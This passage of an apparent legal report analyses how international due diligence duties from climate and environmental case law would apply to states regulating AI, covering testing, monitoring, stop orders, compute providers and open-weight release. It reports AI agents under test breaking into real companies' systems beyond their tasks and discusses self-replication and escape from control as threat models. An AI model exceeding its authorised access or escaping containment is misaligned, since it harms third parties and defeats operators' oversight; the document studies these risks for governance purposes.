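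Cheigh (2024), in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, points out that the Tribunal did not clarify what "stringent" means. The Tribunal did say that the standard does not require a state to guarantee the result or end all emissions at once.

The Tribunal also made the standard objective. The Convention lets each state choose its measures, but a state's belief that they are sufficient does not make them so. A tribunal can check the choice against the science and the international rules. Some states wanted to treat the 1.5°C limit as a legal minimum. The Tribunal declined because science, though crucial, is only one factor. It also rejected the argument that a state satisfies the Convention simply by complying with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty in which states set their own targets for cutting emissions.

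Richer states must do more than poorer ones, but a poorer state must still do whatever it can and may not use its limited means as an excuse for undue delay. Private companies cause most emissions, and the Tribunal considered due diligence especially relevant in that situation. A state must have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must make them work. The Tribunal thought it unreasonable to hold a state that does this responsible merely because pollution occurred.

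Article 194(2) separately covers pollution that crosses borders, and the Tribunal said that the standard for it "can be even more stringent". Some participants had objected that emissions accumulate in the atmosphere for decades, so the provision cannot sensibly require a state to stop them from spreading. The Tribunal saw no convincing reason to exclude emissions. It acknowledged that showing how one state's emissions damage another would be difficult, but regarded this as a problem of proving causation, which does not stop the duty from applying.

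### The ICJ's opinion

The ICJ's opinion is more useful for AI than the ITLOS opinion, which interpreted a treaty about the sea. The General Assembly asked the ICJ about international law as a whole, so the Court's answer also covered custom. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, gives the example of the United States, which will still owe the customary duties after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect.

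The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) rejected some states' argument that the duty of prevention covers only direct cross-border harm, like the fumes in the Trail Smelter case, and not a global process to which everyone contributes. In 1996, the Court had already described the duty as protecting areas beyond any state's control, which is hard to reconcile with a rule limited to harm between neighbours.

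The Court had held in the Srebrenica case that due diligence depends on the circumstances of each state, but it reasoned that a court can still identify a general standard from "the overall character of the risk". The danger to the climate was "indisputably established", urgent, and universal in that every state contributes to it and suffers from it. The Court concluded that the standard was stringent and that states owed "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention". This comes closer to a definition than anything in the ITLOS opinion. A state that owes stringent care must make a greater effort to check that its rules are working.

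Like ITLOS, the Court held that the standard is objective, but it was more specific about how wealth affects it. Developed states must meet a more demanding standard on climate change, though the standard depends on each state's actual means rather than on whether it is classed as developed. As a state grows richer, it must do more. A state that cannot obtain or act on the relevant science may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm, but limited means never exempt a state altogether. For AI, this would mean that a middle-income country that sets out to attract AI laboratories cannot rely indefinitely on the standard that applied before it had any.

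The Court required emissions rules that bind both public and private operators, with effective monitoring and enforcement. It also said that granting fossil fuel licences and subsidies could breach a state's obligations, which is relevant when a government decides whether to permit the release of an AI model.

Foster reads the Court as implying that due diligence is the standard for every obligation of conduct. If she is right, the list of factors is useful well beyond environmental law. The Court also considered that a state that fully complies with the climate treaties in good faith probably complies, in substance, with its customary duties. A state outside the treaties can meet the customary standard by cooperating in an equivalent way, and otherwise has the full burden of showing that its policies are adequate. Foster wonders whether the Court is reversing the usual burden of proof, but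 that may be reading too much into a carefully hedged passage.

### The Inter-American Court's opinion

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights approached the same subject through human rights in Advisory Opinion 32/25, which Chile and Colombia requested and which became public on 3 July 2025. Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, describes the opinion's standard of enhanced due diligence as history-making. Verfassungsblog's *Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025) connects the standard to the Court's finding that the world faces a climate emergency.

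According to Columbia Law School, the elements that enhanced diligence adds to the other courts' lists include permanent monitoring of the effects of a state's measures, transparency, access to information and to justice, and supervision of companies' own due diligence. ELAW notes that a low level of development does not exempt a state from acting diligently. The Court also relied on the IPCC. CEJIL's *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025) records the IPCC's warning that warming above 1.5°C could trigger tipping points with irreversible effects.

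The Court went furthest on irreversible damage, holding that a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside even by treaty, prohibits human conduct that causes massive and irreversible harm to the vital balance of the ecosystem. I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* reports that the judges were not unanimous on some of the opinion's most ambitious points. Verfassungsblog (2026) calls this step the opinion's "most legally audacious" in terms of the sources of law. The ICJ did not call any climate duty peremptory three weeks later. A claimant in an AI case should therefore not rely on this norm, which in any event concerns ecosystems. The opinion is more useful as evidence that courts demand more care when damage is irreversible.

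Human rights law also suits runaway AI because its duty to protect life can cover threats that do not come from a person who meant harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that the European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a natural disaster. The article also says that the Inter-American Court's principle on cross-border damage "clearly" applies to AI developed within a state, but "clearly" is too strong because that principle came from environmental cases.

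### What carries over to AI

When ITLOS and the ICJ called the climate standard stringent, both relied on a danger that was grave and highly probable. Nobody has yet shown that runaway AI poses a danger that is both. Another intrusion like those of 2026 is likely, but people have so far detected and ended them. A system that nobody can stop could do far worse damage, but nobody can show that one is likely. Severity alone therefore supports a high standard of care for the gravest AI risks, but it does not prove that the climate standard applies to them.

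Irreversibility is a stronger parallel, at least for self-replication. ITLOS noted that harm to the sea would continue even if emissions stopped, because of the gases already in the atmosphere. Copies of an AI system on machines around the world would present a similar problem, since switching off the original would not remove them. The parallel is imperfect because technicians can wipe a copy once they find it, whereas no one can yet recover most of the gas. The problem is smaller when an agent has exceeded its task but still runs only on its developer's servers, because the company can shut it down, although it cannot make stolen data secret again.

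AI harm also crosses borders easily. The Trail smelter could damage only places the wind reached, but an AI agent can reach any connected machine. ITLOS's remark about even more stringent care supports a higher standard here, because the Tribunal based it on the nature of cross-border pollution. But the Tribunal was comparing two paragraphs of one treaty, and the duty of prevention mostly concerns cross-border harm anyway, so the fact that harm crosses a border cannot by itself justify a stringent standard.

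The ICJ's point that every state contributes to climate change does not carry over to AI, because only a few states host the laboratories that build the most capable systems. This helps a claimant against those states. A government whose laboratory trained the runaway system cannot argue, as a country that produces 1% of the world's emissions can, that its own restraint would change little. Such a government also usually has considerable power to act, as the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

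### What does not carry over

The ICJ could call the climate risk indisputable because the IPCC had assessed decades of research. AI has no body of comparable authority, and experts still disagree about how likely an extreme loss of control is. A respondent state would point out that the Court said the standard becomes more demanding where there is "generally recognized scientific evidence" that significant harm is highly probable, and that no such evidence exists for an unstoppable AI system.

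This objection is much weaker for ordinary agent misconduct, which companies have disclosed and the UK AI Security Institute has measured in tests. People can still dispute how much damage agents will do abroad, but it is hard to dispute that they sometimes break into systems without being instructed to.

Under the precautionary approach, a state may not ignore plausible signs of grave danger while it waits for certainty. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea thought this approach all the more necessary where the damage might be serious and irreversible, but it was relying on an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that such damage was possible. Precaution can require a government to act on an uncertain AI risk, but the tribunal's opinion does not establish that precaution makes the required standard of care stringent.

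The lack of a treaty target creates a different problem. Both courts used the 1.5°C goal to give content to the duty, although ITLOS refused to treat it as the only measure. With a target, a tribunal can ask whether a country's plans contribute enough to meeting it. No treaty sets a maximum acceptable probability of an AI escape, or a level of capability at which development must pause. A tribunal that called the AI standard stringent could find that a government should have done more, but would struggle to say how much more. The gap can also hurt the respondent. A state that complies with the climate treaties has a good argument that it also complies with customary law, but a state accused over AI has no equivalent treaty to cite.

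There are no settled technical standards for loss of control, which has no agreed definition, let alone an agreed test. The ICJ accepted that non-binding norms and recommended technical practices can count toward the standard of care, so a claimant might cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code would be fairly persuasive against an EU member but much less so against the United States or China, which had no part in adopting it.

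Many of the most important precautions are not specific to AI. Anthropic's models reached three organisations through an internet connection that should not have been there, and checking for such connections is ordinary computer security. The ICJ expects states to use readily available technology when it can address a risk, so a government that never required laboratories to make these checks could not excuse itself by saying that the science of AI is young.

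### Solar radiation modification

Lawyers have already tried to apply the duty of prevention to one risky technology, solar radiation modification, before it has done any harm. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, for example by having aircraft spray particles into the upper atmosphere. Governments fund research on it, but nobody currently deploys it. It could disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer. If a long-running spraying programme suddenly stopped, temperatures would jump, an effect known as termination shock.

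Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that customary law already limits what states may do with solar radiation modification. She distinguishes a backward-looking side of prevention, which deals with harm that has happened, from a forward-looking side, which requires states to avoid the risk. There is no treaty on solar radiation modification, and UNEP calls knowledge of it "extremely limited". AI closely resembles it in these respects, which suggests that neither the absence of a treaty nor scientific uncertainty exempts a technology from the duty of prevention.

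Two months after Sulyok's article appeared, the ICJ confirmed that a state is subject to the duty before any harm has occurred if there is a risk of significant harm. Being subject to the duty does not mean having breached it, though, and Sulyok acknowledges that no judgment has yet found a breach of its forward-looking side without material harm. This fits the ICJ's approach in the Srebrenica case to when a breach occurs. Her best judicial support for the forward-looking side is a dissent in *Pulp Mills*, in which two judges wrote that preventing harm makes more sense than compensating for it when the harm would be irreversible.

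The most ambitious reading she describes would turn the duty of prevention into a ban on technologies that cannot be used without causing serious harm abroad. She thinks it takes only one more logical step to read the ITLOS opinion as ultimately requiring an end to fossil fuels. The Tribunal left some room for this by referring to eventually preventing such pollution altogether. But the argument depends on harm being more or less inevitable. Burning fossil fuels always emits greenhouse gases, and large-scale spraying would always affect other countries' weather, whereas most AI agents harm nobody. On this reasoning, a ban could at most cover acts like deliberately releasing a system known to replicate itself, not the development of agents in general.

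Two details of the solar geoengineering debate bear on the standard of care for AI. Scholars who call the danger foreseeable rely on the IPCC's high-confidence statements about termination shock, so even there the argument rests largely on a specific scientific finding. It is also unsettled whether research demands less care than deployment. A lower standard for AI research is hard to defend after the incidents of 2026, in which agents under test broke into the systems of real companies.

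### The standard that is defensible today

For ordinary agent misconduct, the defensible standard is ordinary due diligence. That standard is still demanding for a state that hosts leading laboratories, because the risk is now well known, the basic precautions are cheap and the state has the power to impose them. A claimant would gain little by arguing for a stringent standard, because it would have to defend the whole climate analogy to reach a result that the ordinary factors already support. For a state with few resources, the same factors might require only a prompt response to an alert.

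A heightened standard of care is defensible for AI systems capable of self-replication, though no court has adopted one and a cautious tribunal could refuse to. The harm from such systems could be disastrous and irreversible, and precaution justifies acting despite some scientific uncertainty. The standard should apply to containment measures and checks that they work, rather than to everything a laboratory does. It should fall mainly on the states where companies develop or store these systems, since other governments can do little before an escape.

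Deciding which systems qualify is difficult. Models that succeed at most component tasks in simplified tests may still fail under real conditions. A reasonable threshold would be a credible test in which a model completes the whole process without human help, even in a simplified setting. Below that threshold, the state still has to make sure someone is testing, because the ICJ expects states to pursue the information they need.

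Three developments could raise these standards, and they would not affect both kinds of system equally.

| Development | Ordinary agent misconduct | Replication-capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty with a measurable limit | Little change unless the treaty also covers intrusions | The largest change: the limit would bind the parties directly and could help a tribunal judge what non-parties owe under custom |
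| An agreed technical standard | Probably the largest change, since a state that ignored agreed rules on isolating and monitoring agents would have little defence | Would settle which systems qualify and what containment they need |
| A scientific finding | Reliable figures showing that agents often cause serious damage in ordinary use would justify a stricter standard | A broadly accepted assessment that models can replicate under real conditions would supply much of what the climate analogy now lacks |

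A treaty needs governments to agree, and an agreed standard needs at least wide acceptance, but a finding could come from a single institute or incident. It would raise the standard of care only from the time when states knew or should have known of it. If a government's laboratory produced the first confirmed case of an AI replicating itself outside a test, the government's conduct before the escape would therefore be judged by the evidence that existed then.

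## Choosing regulatory measures that would meet the duty

A state that knows how much care it owes must still decide which laws, agencies and budgets will provide it. International law offers no model AI statute, but it describes how a careful state handles a dangerous private activity. The main sources are the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention and two ICJ judgments about construction beside rivers. Neither the Commission nor the Court was considering AI, so the measures below extend their reasoning to it.

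### What the 2001 articles require of a regulator

Article 6 of the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires a state of origin to make its prior authorisation a condition for any activity that risks significant harm abroad, any major change to such an activity, and any planned change that would make a harmless activity risky. The International Law Commission's examples of major changes include extra production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology. By analogy, a laboratory that connects an existing model to the internet and lets it run its own programs has changed the activity, even though the model is the same.

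Article 6 also applies to activities that began before the state adopted the rule. The Commission thought operators might need time to comply, and left each state to decide whether the activity should stop in the meantime. If an operator breaks the terms of its authorisation, the state must respond, if necessary by withdrawing it.

Under article 7, the state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries. The operator normally carries out the assessment, but the Commission presumed that the state would designate an authority to evaluate it and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. A government can therefore let a laboratory test its own model, but if the regulator approves a careless assessment, the government is also responsible for the mistake.

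Article 5 adds monitoring, which usually means inspection. The state does not have to help run the activity. When a private company is in charge, the state's job is to set up and apply a suitable regulatory framework.

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty that states have concluded on the basis of the 2001 articles. The ICJ has since endorsed assessment, monitoring and enforcement as parts of due diligence, but neither of its river judgments held that customary law requires a licence. An affected state would do better to present a missing licence as evidence of a lack of due diligence than to plead it as a separate breach.

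### Impact assessment before the ICJ

In late 2010, Costa Rica began building a road nearly 160 km long. About 108 km of it ran beside the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, and roughly half of that stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact before starting work.

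Costa Rica's lawyers said officials had made a preliminary assessment and found no risk of significant harm. The Court accepted that a preliminary assessment can be enough to establish whether there is a risk, but Costa Rica produced no evidence that anyone had made one. An AI regulator that decides a model is harmless should therefore write down its reasons at the time.

Costa Rica also argued that an emergency, caused by Nicaragua's occupation of disputed land nearby, excused it from the assessment. The Court replied that an exemption in Costa Rican law could not affect an international obligation. It left open whether an emergency could ever excuse a state, because it found none that justified skipping the assessment. The road would take years to build, and the government had declared the emergency only after work began. A state that skipped safety tests because a rival's laboratories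 were catching up would face the same difficulty, since a race that lasts for years is hard to justify as an emergency.

Costa Rica's last defence was a series of studies it had produced from 2012 onwards. The Court found that these measured harm from existing stretches of road and did not evaluate future risk. Testing a model after release is useful, but on this reasoning it does not replace testing beforehand.

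The same judgment also dealt with Nicaragua's programme to dredge the river, which Nicaragua had studied in 2006. The Court found that the programme carried no risk of significant harm across the border, so Nicaragua did not need a full impact assessment. This makes the rule practical for AI, because a ministry can use a short preliminary check to clear an agent that sorts invoices and save the full assessment for agents that could break into networks.

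The 2015 judgment also weakens the objection that *Pulp Mills* requires an assessment only for industrial activity, which might not include training an AI model. The Court held that the underlying principle applies generally to proposed activities that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. A state of origin can still object that the Court was discussing environmental harm.

In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice (2010) held that each state decides what an environmental impact assessment contains but must consider the project's nature, size and likely effects. It also required continuous monitoring once operations had started and, where necessary, throughout the project's life.

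The Court did not treat every lapse as a breach. On 9 January 2008, the concentration of chlorinated compounds in the mill's discharge reached 13 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 6, but without convincing evidence of a more enduring problem, the Court could not conclude that Uruguay had broken the river treaty. Similarly, a single agent escaping its limits does not show that its government was careless, though repeated escapes at several laboratories under the same government would be stronger evidence. A tribunal might be less tolerant with AI, because one escape could do far more damage than one day of excess discharge.

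### The checklist

These sources support eight measures, some of them more firmly than others.

| Measure | Main legal support | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Article 5 and *Pulp Mills*; the ICJ's climate opinion also required rules that bind private operators | Firm |
| Prior authorisation of risky training and deployment | Article 6 | Fairly firm as evidence of care, doubtful as a separate duty |
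| Independent testing for replication and loss of control | Article 7 and the two river judgments | Firm that someone must assess and an authority must check; independent testers are an inference |
| Secure test environments | *Pulp Mills*, on the careful choice of technology | Firm in principle, with no agreed technical standard |
| Monitoring of running agents | Article 5 and *Pulp Mills* | Firm |
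| Duties on cloud and compute providers | A state's authority over machines on its territory | An inference |
| Power to order a stop | Article 6, on withdrawing authorisation | Firm |
| Enforcement | *Pulp Mills* and the Seabed Disputes Chamber | Firm |

The Commission expected operators to bear the costs of prevention. The state pays for administration, including officials who understand what the laboratories show them.

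### Binding rules and prior authorisation

A binding AI rule would specify which developers it covers and what conduct it forbids, such as testing, outside an approved environment, a model's ability to attack networks. Such a law costs little to write, and complying with it costs a large laboratory little compared with training a model. The usual problem is that the law becomes outdated.

The International Law Commission decided not to attach a list of hazardous activities to its articles. It thought that evolving technology would quickly make any list outdated, and that risk depends mainly on the application, its context and how it is operated. Both objections apply to the usual trigger in AI laws, the amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators can check that figure fairly easily, but a small model with access to a company's servers may be more dangerous than a large one that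 only answers questions. A sensible law would use computation as a first filter and let the regulator add individual models that fall below the threshold.

States could require a developer to obtain authorisation before starting a training run that it expects to produce a model capable of self-replication, and again before anyone uses the model. The second authorisation should cover use by the developer's own staff as well as its customers, because agents can escape from a laboratory before the model is released.

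Authorisation is the most expensive measure for industry. A company could lose its lead over a competitor because of a two-month delay, and large firms can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Authorisation fails when the regulator approves everything, or when a company describes a dangerous new ability as a routine update. The Commission's rule on major changes solves the second problem only if the regulator can see what has changed.

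### Testing, and making the tests safe

An independent tester, either a public institute or an approved outside body, would test whether a model can copy itself and whether it takes actions its operators did not authorise, then report to the regulator. Testers need access to the model before release, computing power, and skilled staff, for whom they would compete with laboratories.

Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a trial of 122 runs (the number in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests) has about an 89% chance of missing it:

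- 0.999¹²² ≈ 0.89

If a model shows runaway behaviour once in every 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A clean result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence about a service that will run millions of times. An agent may also behave differently in real use, with other tools and other people. A regulator should ask how many runs the testers made and under what conditions, as well as whether the model passed.

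Testing is also dangerous in itself, which makes AI unusual. Costa Rica's officials could have studied the soil beside the river without polluting the water, but a laboratory that wants to know whether an agent can break into a network has to let it try. The 2026 intrusions began with such tests. A government that requires dangerous tests without requiring safe places to run them could make an escape more likely.

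Under *Pulp Mills*, due diligence includes careful consideration of the technology a plant will use. For AI tests, the regulator could require laboratories to confirm before each test that the environment is closed, have someone outside the testing team approve it, and keep records that the agent cannot alter. These rules should also bind contractors, because an outside partner left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet.

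These precautions probably offer the most benefit for the effort of any item on the checklist. They take some engineering time and slow the tests down. They fail when staff copy an old configuration without checking it, or grant an exception for an urgent test and forget to remove it. Surprise inspections would catch some of these lapses.

### Monitoring agents at work

Uruguay's monitoring of the pulp mill is a useful model because the government did not depend on the company for data. The country's environmental agency sampled sixteen sites, while the mill's owner sampled four and reported the results. Monitoring began in 2006, before the mill opened, so there was a baseline for comparison.

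An AI regulator could not watch every agent, and it should not try, because that would mean reading a great deal of private correspondence. It could require developers to keep logs, look for signs that an agent has strayed from its task, and let inspectors examine samples. It could also run its own agents through developers' commercial services, much as Uruguay took its own water samples.

The main drawback of monitoring is false alarms. Suppose a service runs one million agents a day, one of them does something seriously wrong, and the monitoring system wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Staff would have to check about 1,000 false alerts a day to find one real incident. At ten minutes an alert, that is about 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to make the system less sensitive, so the regulator should ask to see changes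 to its settings.

### Duties on cloud and compute providers

Regulating cloud companies gives a government some reach over agents whose developers are abroad. *From Compute to Coercion* would base these companies' duties partly on how much control they have over the infrastructure. A firm that rents out thousands of advanced chips would then have to know much more about its customers than one that hosts restaurant websites.

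Providers would pay for identity checks and record-keeping, and customers would lose some privacy. The checks fail if a customer divides a large job among several providers. A provider that can see only how much computing power a customer uses will also struggle to tell a runaway agent from one doing a lot of legitimate work.

### Stop orders and enforcement

The legal power to order a company to stop an AI agent has to exist before the government needs it. The law should specify which official can give the order, how quickly the company must obey and who hears an appeal. Otherwise, the government will be looking for a legal basis while the agent is still running, as the United States seems to have done when it used export control law for its directive of 12 June 2026.

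The Commission took some time to agree on duties of this kind. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), by the Commission's former rapporteur on the subject, describes a draft article that would have required states to make operators contain the harm after an accident. Members disagreed about whether such measures counted as prevention, and the Commission declined to approve the article in 1994 before approving it in 1995.

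A stop order can do harm because customers who depend on the service lose it at once. A hospital that uses the same model to read scans could suffer more from the order than from the runaway agent. Governments should therefore be able to order narrower measures, such as cutting off one customer or one tool, and should rehearse these orders with the companies. An order also fails if copies are already running elsewhere. Because a government can abuse this power to silence critics, a court needs to review its use.

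Enforcement needs penalties large enough to matter to the company, as well as the vigilance that *Pulp Mills* requires. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue.

### How existing regimes compare

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most complete regime for general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which lists loss of control among the risks to manage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act mostly require large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents. China has binding rules for AI services offered to the public and a separate, non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

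In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The computation thresholds in the next table refer to the number of arithmetic operations a developer used in training. A threshold of 10²⁵ is ten trillion trillion operations, and 10²⁶ is ten times as many.

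| Regime | Who it covers | Maximum penalty | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can designate others | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
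| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | None of its own | Published in July 2025 |
| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers, on similar thresholds | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China, 2023 generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | In force since 15 August 2023; version 2.0 of the non-binding framework dates from September 2025 |
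| White House accord | Six companies | None | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

Marked against the checklist, the regimes look like this. The EU column combines the Act with the Code.

| Measure | EU | California | New York (from 2027) | China | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Yes | Yes, mainly on transparency | Yes, mainly on transparency | Yes, for public services | No |
| Prior authorisation | No, only notice to the Commission | No | No | Partly: a security assessment and filing before some public services | No |
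| Independent testing | Partly: the Code calls for outside evaluators in many cases | No, but developers must disclose their use of outsiders | No | Partly, with a focus on content | An outside auditor, by promise |
| Secure test environments | Partly, through cybersecurity duties | Partly: companies write their own policies | Partly: companies write their own policies | Recommended at most | Internal controls, by promise |
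| Monitoring of running agents | Partly | Partly, through incident reports | Partly, through incident reports | Partly, mostly of content | Internal controls, by promise |
| Cloud and compute duties | No | No | No | Partly: identity checks for some network services | No |
| Power to order a stop | Yes, for models on the market | No | No | Yes, for public services | No |
| Enforcement | Yes | Yes, but small fines | Yes, but small fines | Yes | No |

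No regime in the table requires a licence before training. The most common weakness is that the rules focus on products, whereas the 2026 intrusions came from tests. The EU Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An agent that was supposed to stay in a closed environment does not fit clearly into either category. Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks over the model's whole life, which narrows the gap, but companies do not have to sign, and Meta declined to in 2025. China's 2023 measures similarly exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China.

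California comes closer to covering tests, because large developers must assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send summaries to the state's emergency services office. It also requires companies to follow their published safety policies, though the companies write these themselves.

The United States can count the California and New York laws in its favour, because the acts of its local authorities are also its own. If Congress or the courts struck these laws down and nothing replaced them, the United States would lose most of the binding AI safety rules it could show a tribunal.

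An adviser can apply the same eight questions to Illinois law and to Australia's planned AI safety law. A planned law does little to meet the duty until it is in force. Announcing it shows that the government knows of the risk, and in the meantime the government has to show care in some other way.

### Whether a state can rely on company self-regulation

The United States could argue that it met its duty by persuading its leading laboratories to regulate themselves. This argument is stronger than critics usually allow. The Commission left states free to choose the form of their measures, and the ICJ left the content of impact assessments to domestic law. Pemmaraju adds that the Commission's 1996 draft aimed to help states permit activities that mostly benefit society. The laboratories' engineers also understand their systems better than officials do and can change a safety procedure in an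 afternoon, whereas a legislature may take years to write a rule and may still get it wrong.

A government might say it had no power over a private company because it had never passed the necessary law. Britain tried a similar defence after the American Civil War. Private British shipyards had built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, and the United States claimed compensation from Britain. Britain told the arbitrators that due diligence meant "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". They objected that this definition overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient, and Britain lost in 1872. The case concerned neutrality in wartime, but the reasoning fits any government that uses this defence.

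A chemical accident is a closer analogy to AI. In 1986, after a fire at a warehouse owned by the Swiss company Sandoz, toxic chemicals flowed down the Rhine into Germany. The Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. One government's admission does not establish a legal rule, but it suggests that states thought the duty required them to regulate even respected companies adequately.

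Self-regulation also has practical weaknesses that bear on whether a state relying on it has taken due care. A company can withdraw a promise when a competitor overtakes it, and companies that made no promise are free to take the risk. Companies also decide what to tell the government, which may learn of a problem only when a foreign victim complains. *From Compute to Coercion* adds that domestic liability usually applies after the harm, so the prospect of lawsuits does not make up for these weaknesses, especially if the damage is irreversible.

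The better view is that a state could meet its duty by adopting a laboratory's own safety policy as the legal standard, provided that the regulator can reject a weak policy, check compliance rather than rely on the laboratory's word, and order the laboratory to stop. California has the beginnings of such a system. The accord does not, because its auditor would report on promises that nobody can enforce.

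What counts as adequate also changes over time. In early 2025, voluntary commitments with some government testing were arguably enough. After July 2026, a state that hosts leading laboratories and relies on the accord alone would probably fall short. A tribunal would also consider a state's other measures. The United States could point to its state laws, its arrangement to test Anthropic's models and its willingness to issue orders. Its case would be weakest on secure test environments, where it has little binding law, and on stop orders, whose legal basis is uncertain.

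### What a state with no frontier laboratory must do

Most countries have no company that trains the most capable models. They can still host rented servers, large data centres or copies of an escaped system, but they do not need an AI safety institute to meet the duty.

The Commission faced a similar problem after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people at and around a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Pemmaraju reports that developing countries worried about being held responsible for risks that only a foreign parent company understood. A 1989 proposal would have bound a state only if it knew, or had means of knowing, that the activity was taking place on its territory. A revised version presumed that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary, but this did not satisfy those countries. The final articles included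 neither version.

The same worry applies to a small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre, since its officials may not know what the machines are doing. The best time to deal with this is before construction, when the government has the most leverage. As a condition of permission, it can require the company to disclose what kinds of systems it will run, accept inspections and name someone who can shut equipment down at any hour.

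For a country without such a data centre, a reasonable minimum would be:

- a law that lets officials order hosting companies to preserve records and disconnect servers, with review by a court
- an emergency team, perhaps shared with neighbouring countries, that can act on a warning at night or on a holiday
- a rough inventory of the larger hosting companies on its territory
- rules for the agents that its own ministries use, because harm done by those agents may count as the state's own act

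These steps need a few lawyers and technicians and a modest budget. The most likely failure is a good law that nobody has used, so the official who receives the first real warning does not know about the power the law grants. A yearly exercise would reduce that risk.

Such a state can rely on foreign governments' published tests and does not have to license models that it cannot evaluate. If a laboratory moved in, or a local company started adapting powerful models that a foreign developer had released to the public, Article 6 would apply to the new activity, and the government would need the rest of the checklist before the work began.

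## Deciding whether to permit open-weight release

Open-weight release means publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Most of the measures that a careful state uses to supervise a laboratory stop working once the model is published, so a state deciding whether to let a developer release a powerful model has to take nearly all of its care beforehand.

### What release changes

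A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, repair a weak safeguard, ban a customer or withdraw the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all of these options, and users can remove the safeguards. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, CAISI, likewise concludes that someone who runs an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well it resists manipulative prompts.

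Open-weight release also leaves the government with fewer ways to stop a model. If Anthropic had published the weights of its two models, the American directive of June 2026 would have stopped only the company's own service.

Release also removes one of the obstacles to self-replication. An agent that runs on a closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself, whereas an agent that runs on an open one can download them. Size is some protection. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, and few machines can run it. But this protection fades, because models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI capabilities.)

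### Licences, subsidies and silence

The best argument that granting permission can itself be a breach comes from the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion. The Court held that a state's failure to take appropriate action against emissions, including by granting fossil fuel exploration licences or subsidies, may be an internationally wrongful act. A licence is the state's own decision, so a claimant does not have to attribute the company's conduct to the state.

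An affected state could argue that permitting the publication of weights is like licensing an oilfield, since neither decision harms anyone directly. About 75% of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from its final use, according to the University of Sussex's *What does the International Court of Justice ruling mean*, and the Court required impact assessments to count these downstream effects. Foster quotes Judges Bhandari and Cleveland, who wrote that fossil fuels "are produced in order to be burned". On this reasoning, a regulator would have to consider what others might do with the weights. A state of origin could object that those people make their own choices, but the same is true of motorists who burn the fuel.

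Licensing oil exploration is an imperfect analogy for permitting open-weight release, because burning oil always produces emissions, while most people who download a model harm nobody. The Court was also applying the stringent standard to a danger it considered indisputable, and it said only that a licence "may" be wrongful. The passage therefore supports a claim against a careless permit, but not against every permit. Releasing weights is worse than licensing an oilfield in one respect, though. A government can revoke an exploration licence and leave the remaining oil in the ground, whereas a developer publishes all the weights at once.

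Most governments have never licensed an open-weight release, but they can still breach their due diligence obligations by failing to regulate the private companies that release models. This is harder to prove than a breach based on a licence, where the claimant can point to a dated decision and a file that shows what officials knew. If the government never decided anything, the claimant has to show that it should have seen the danger and that a careful government would have had a rule.

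Subsidizing a release is harder to defend than staying silent about it, because the government has chosen to help. A government that studied the question and openly decided not to restrict release is in a better position. Its decision can be challenged, as a licence can, but the government can show that it considered the risk.

This difference in proof could tempt officials to avoid looking, but constructive knowledge removes most of the benefit.

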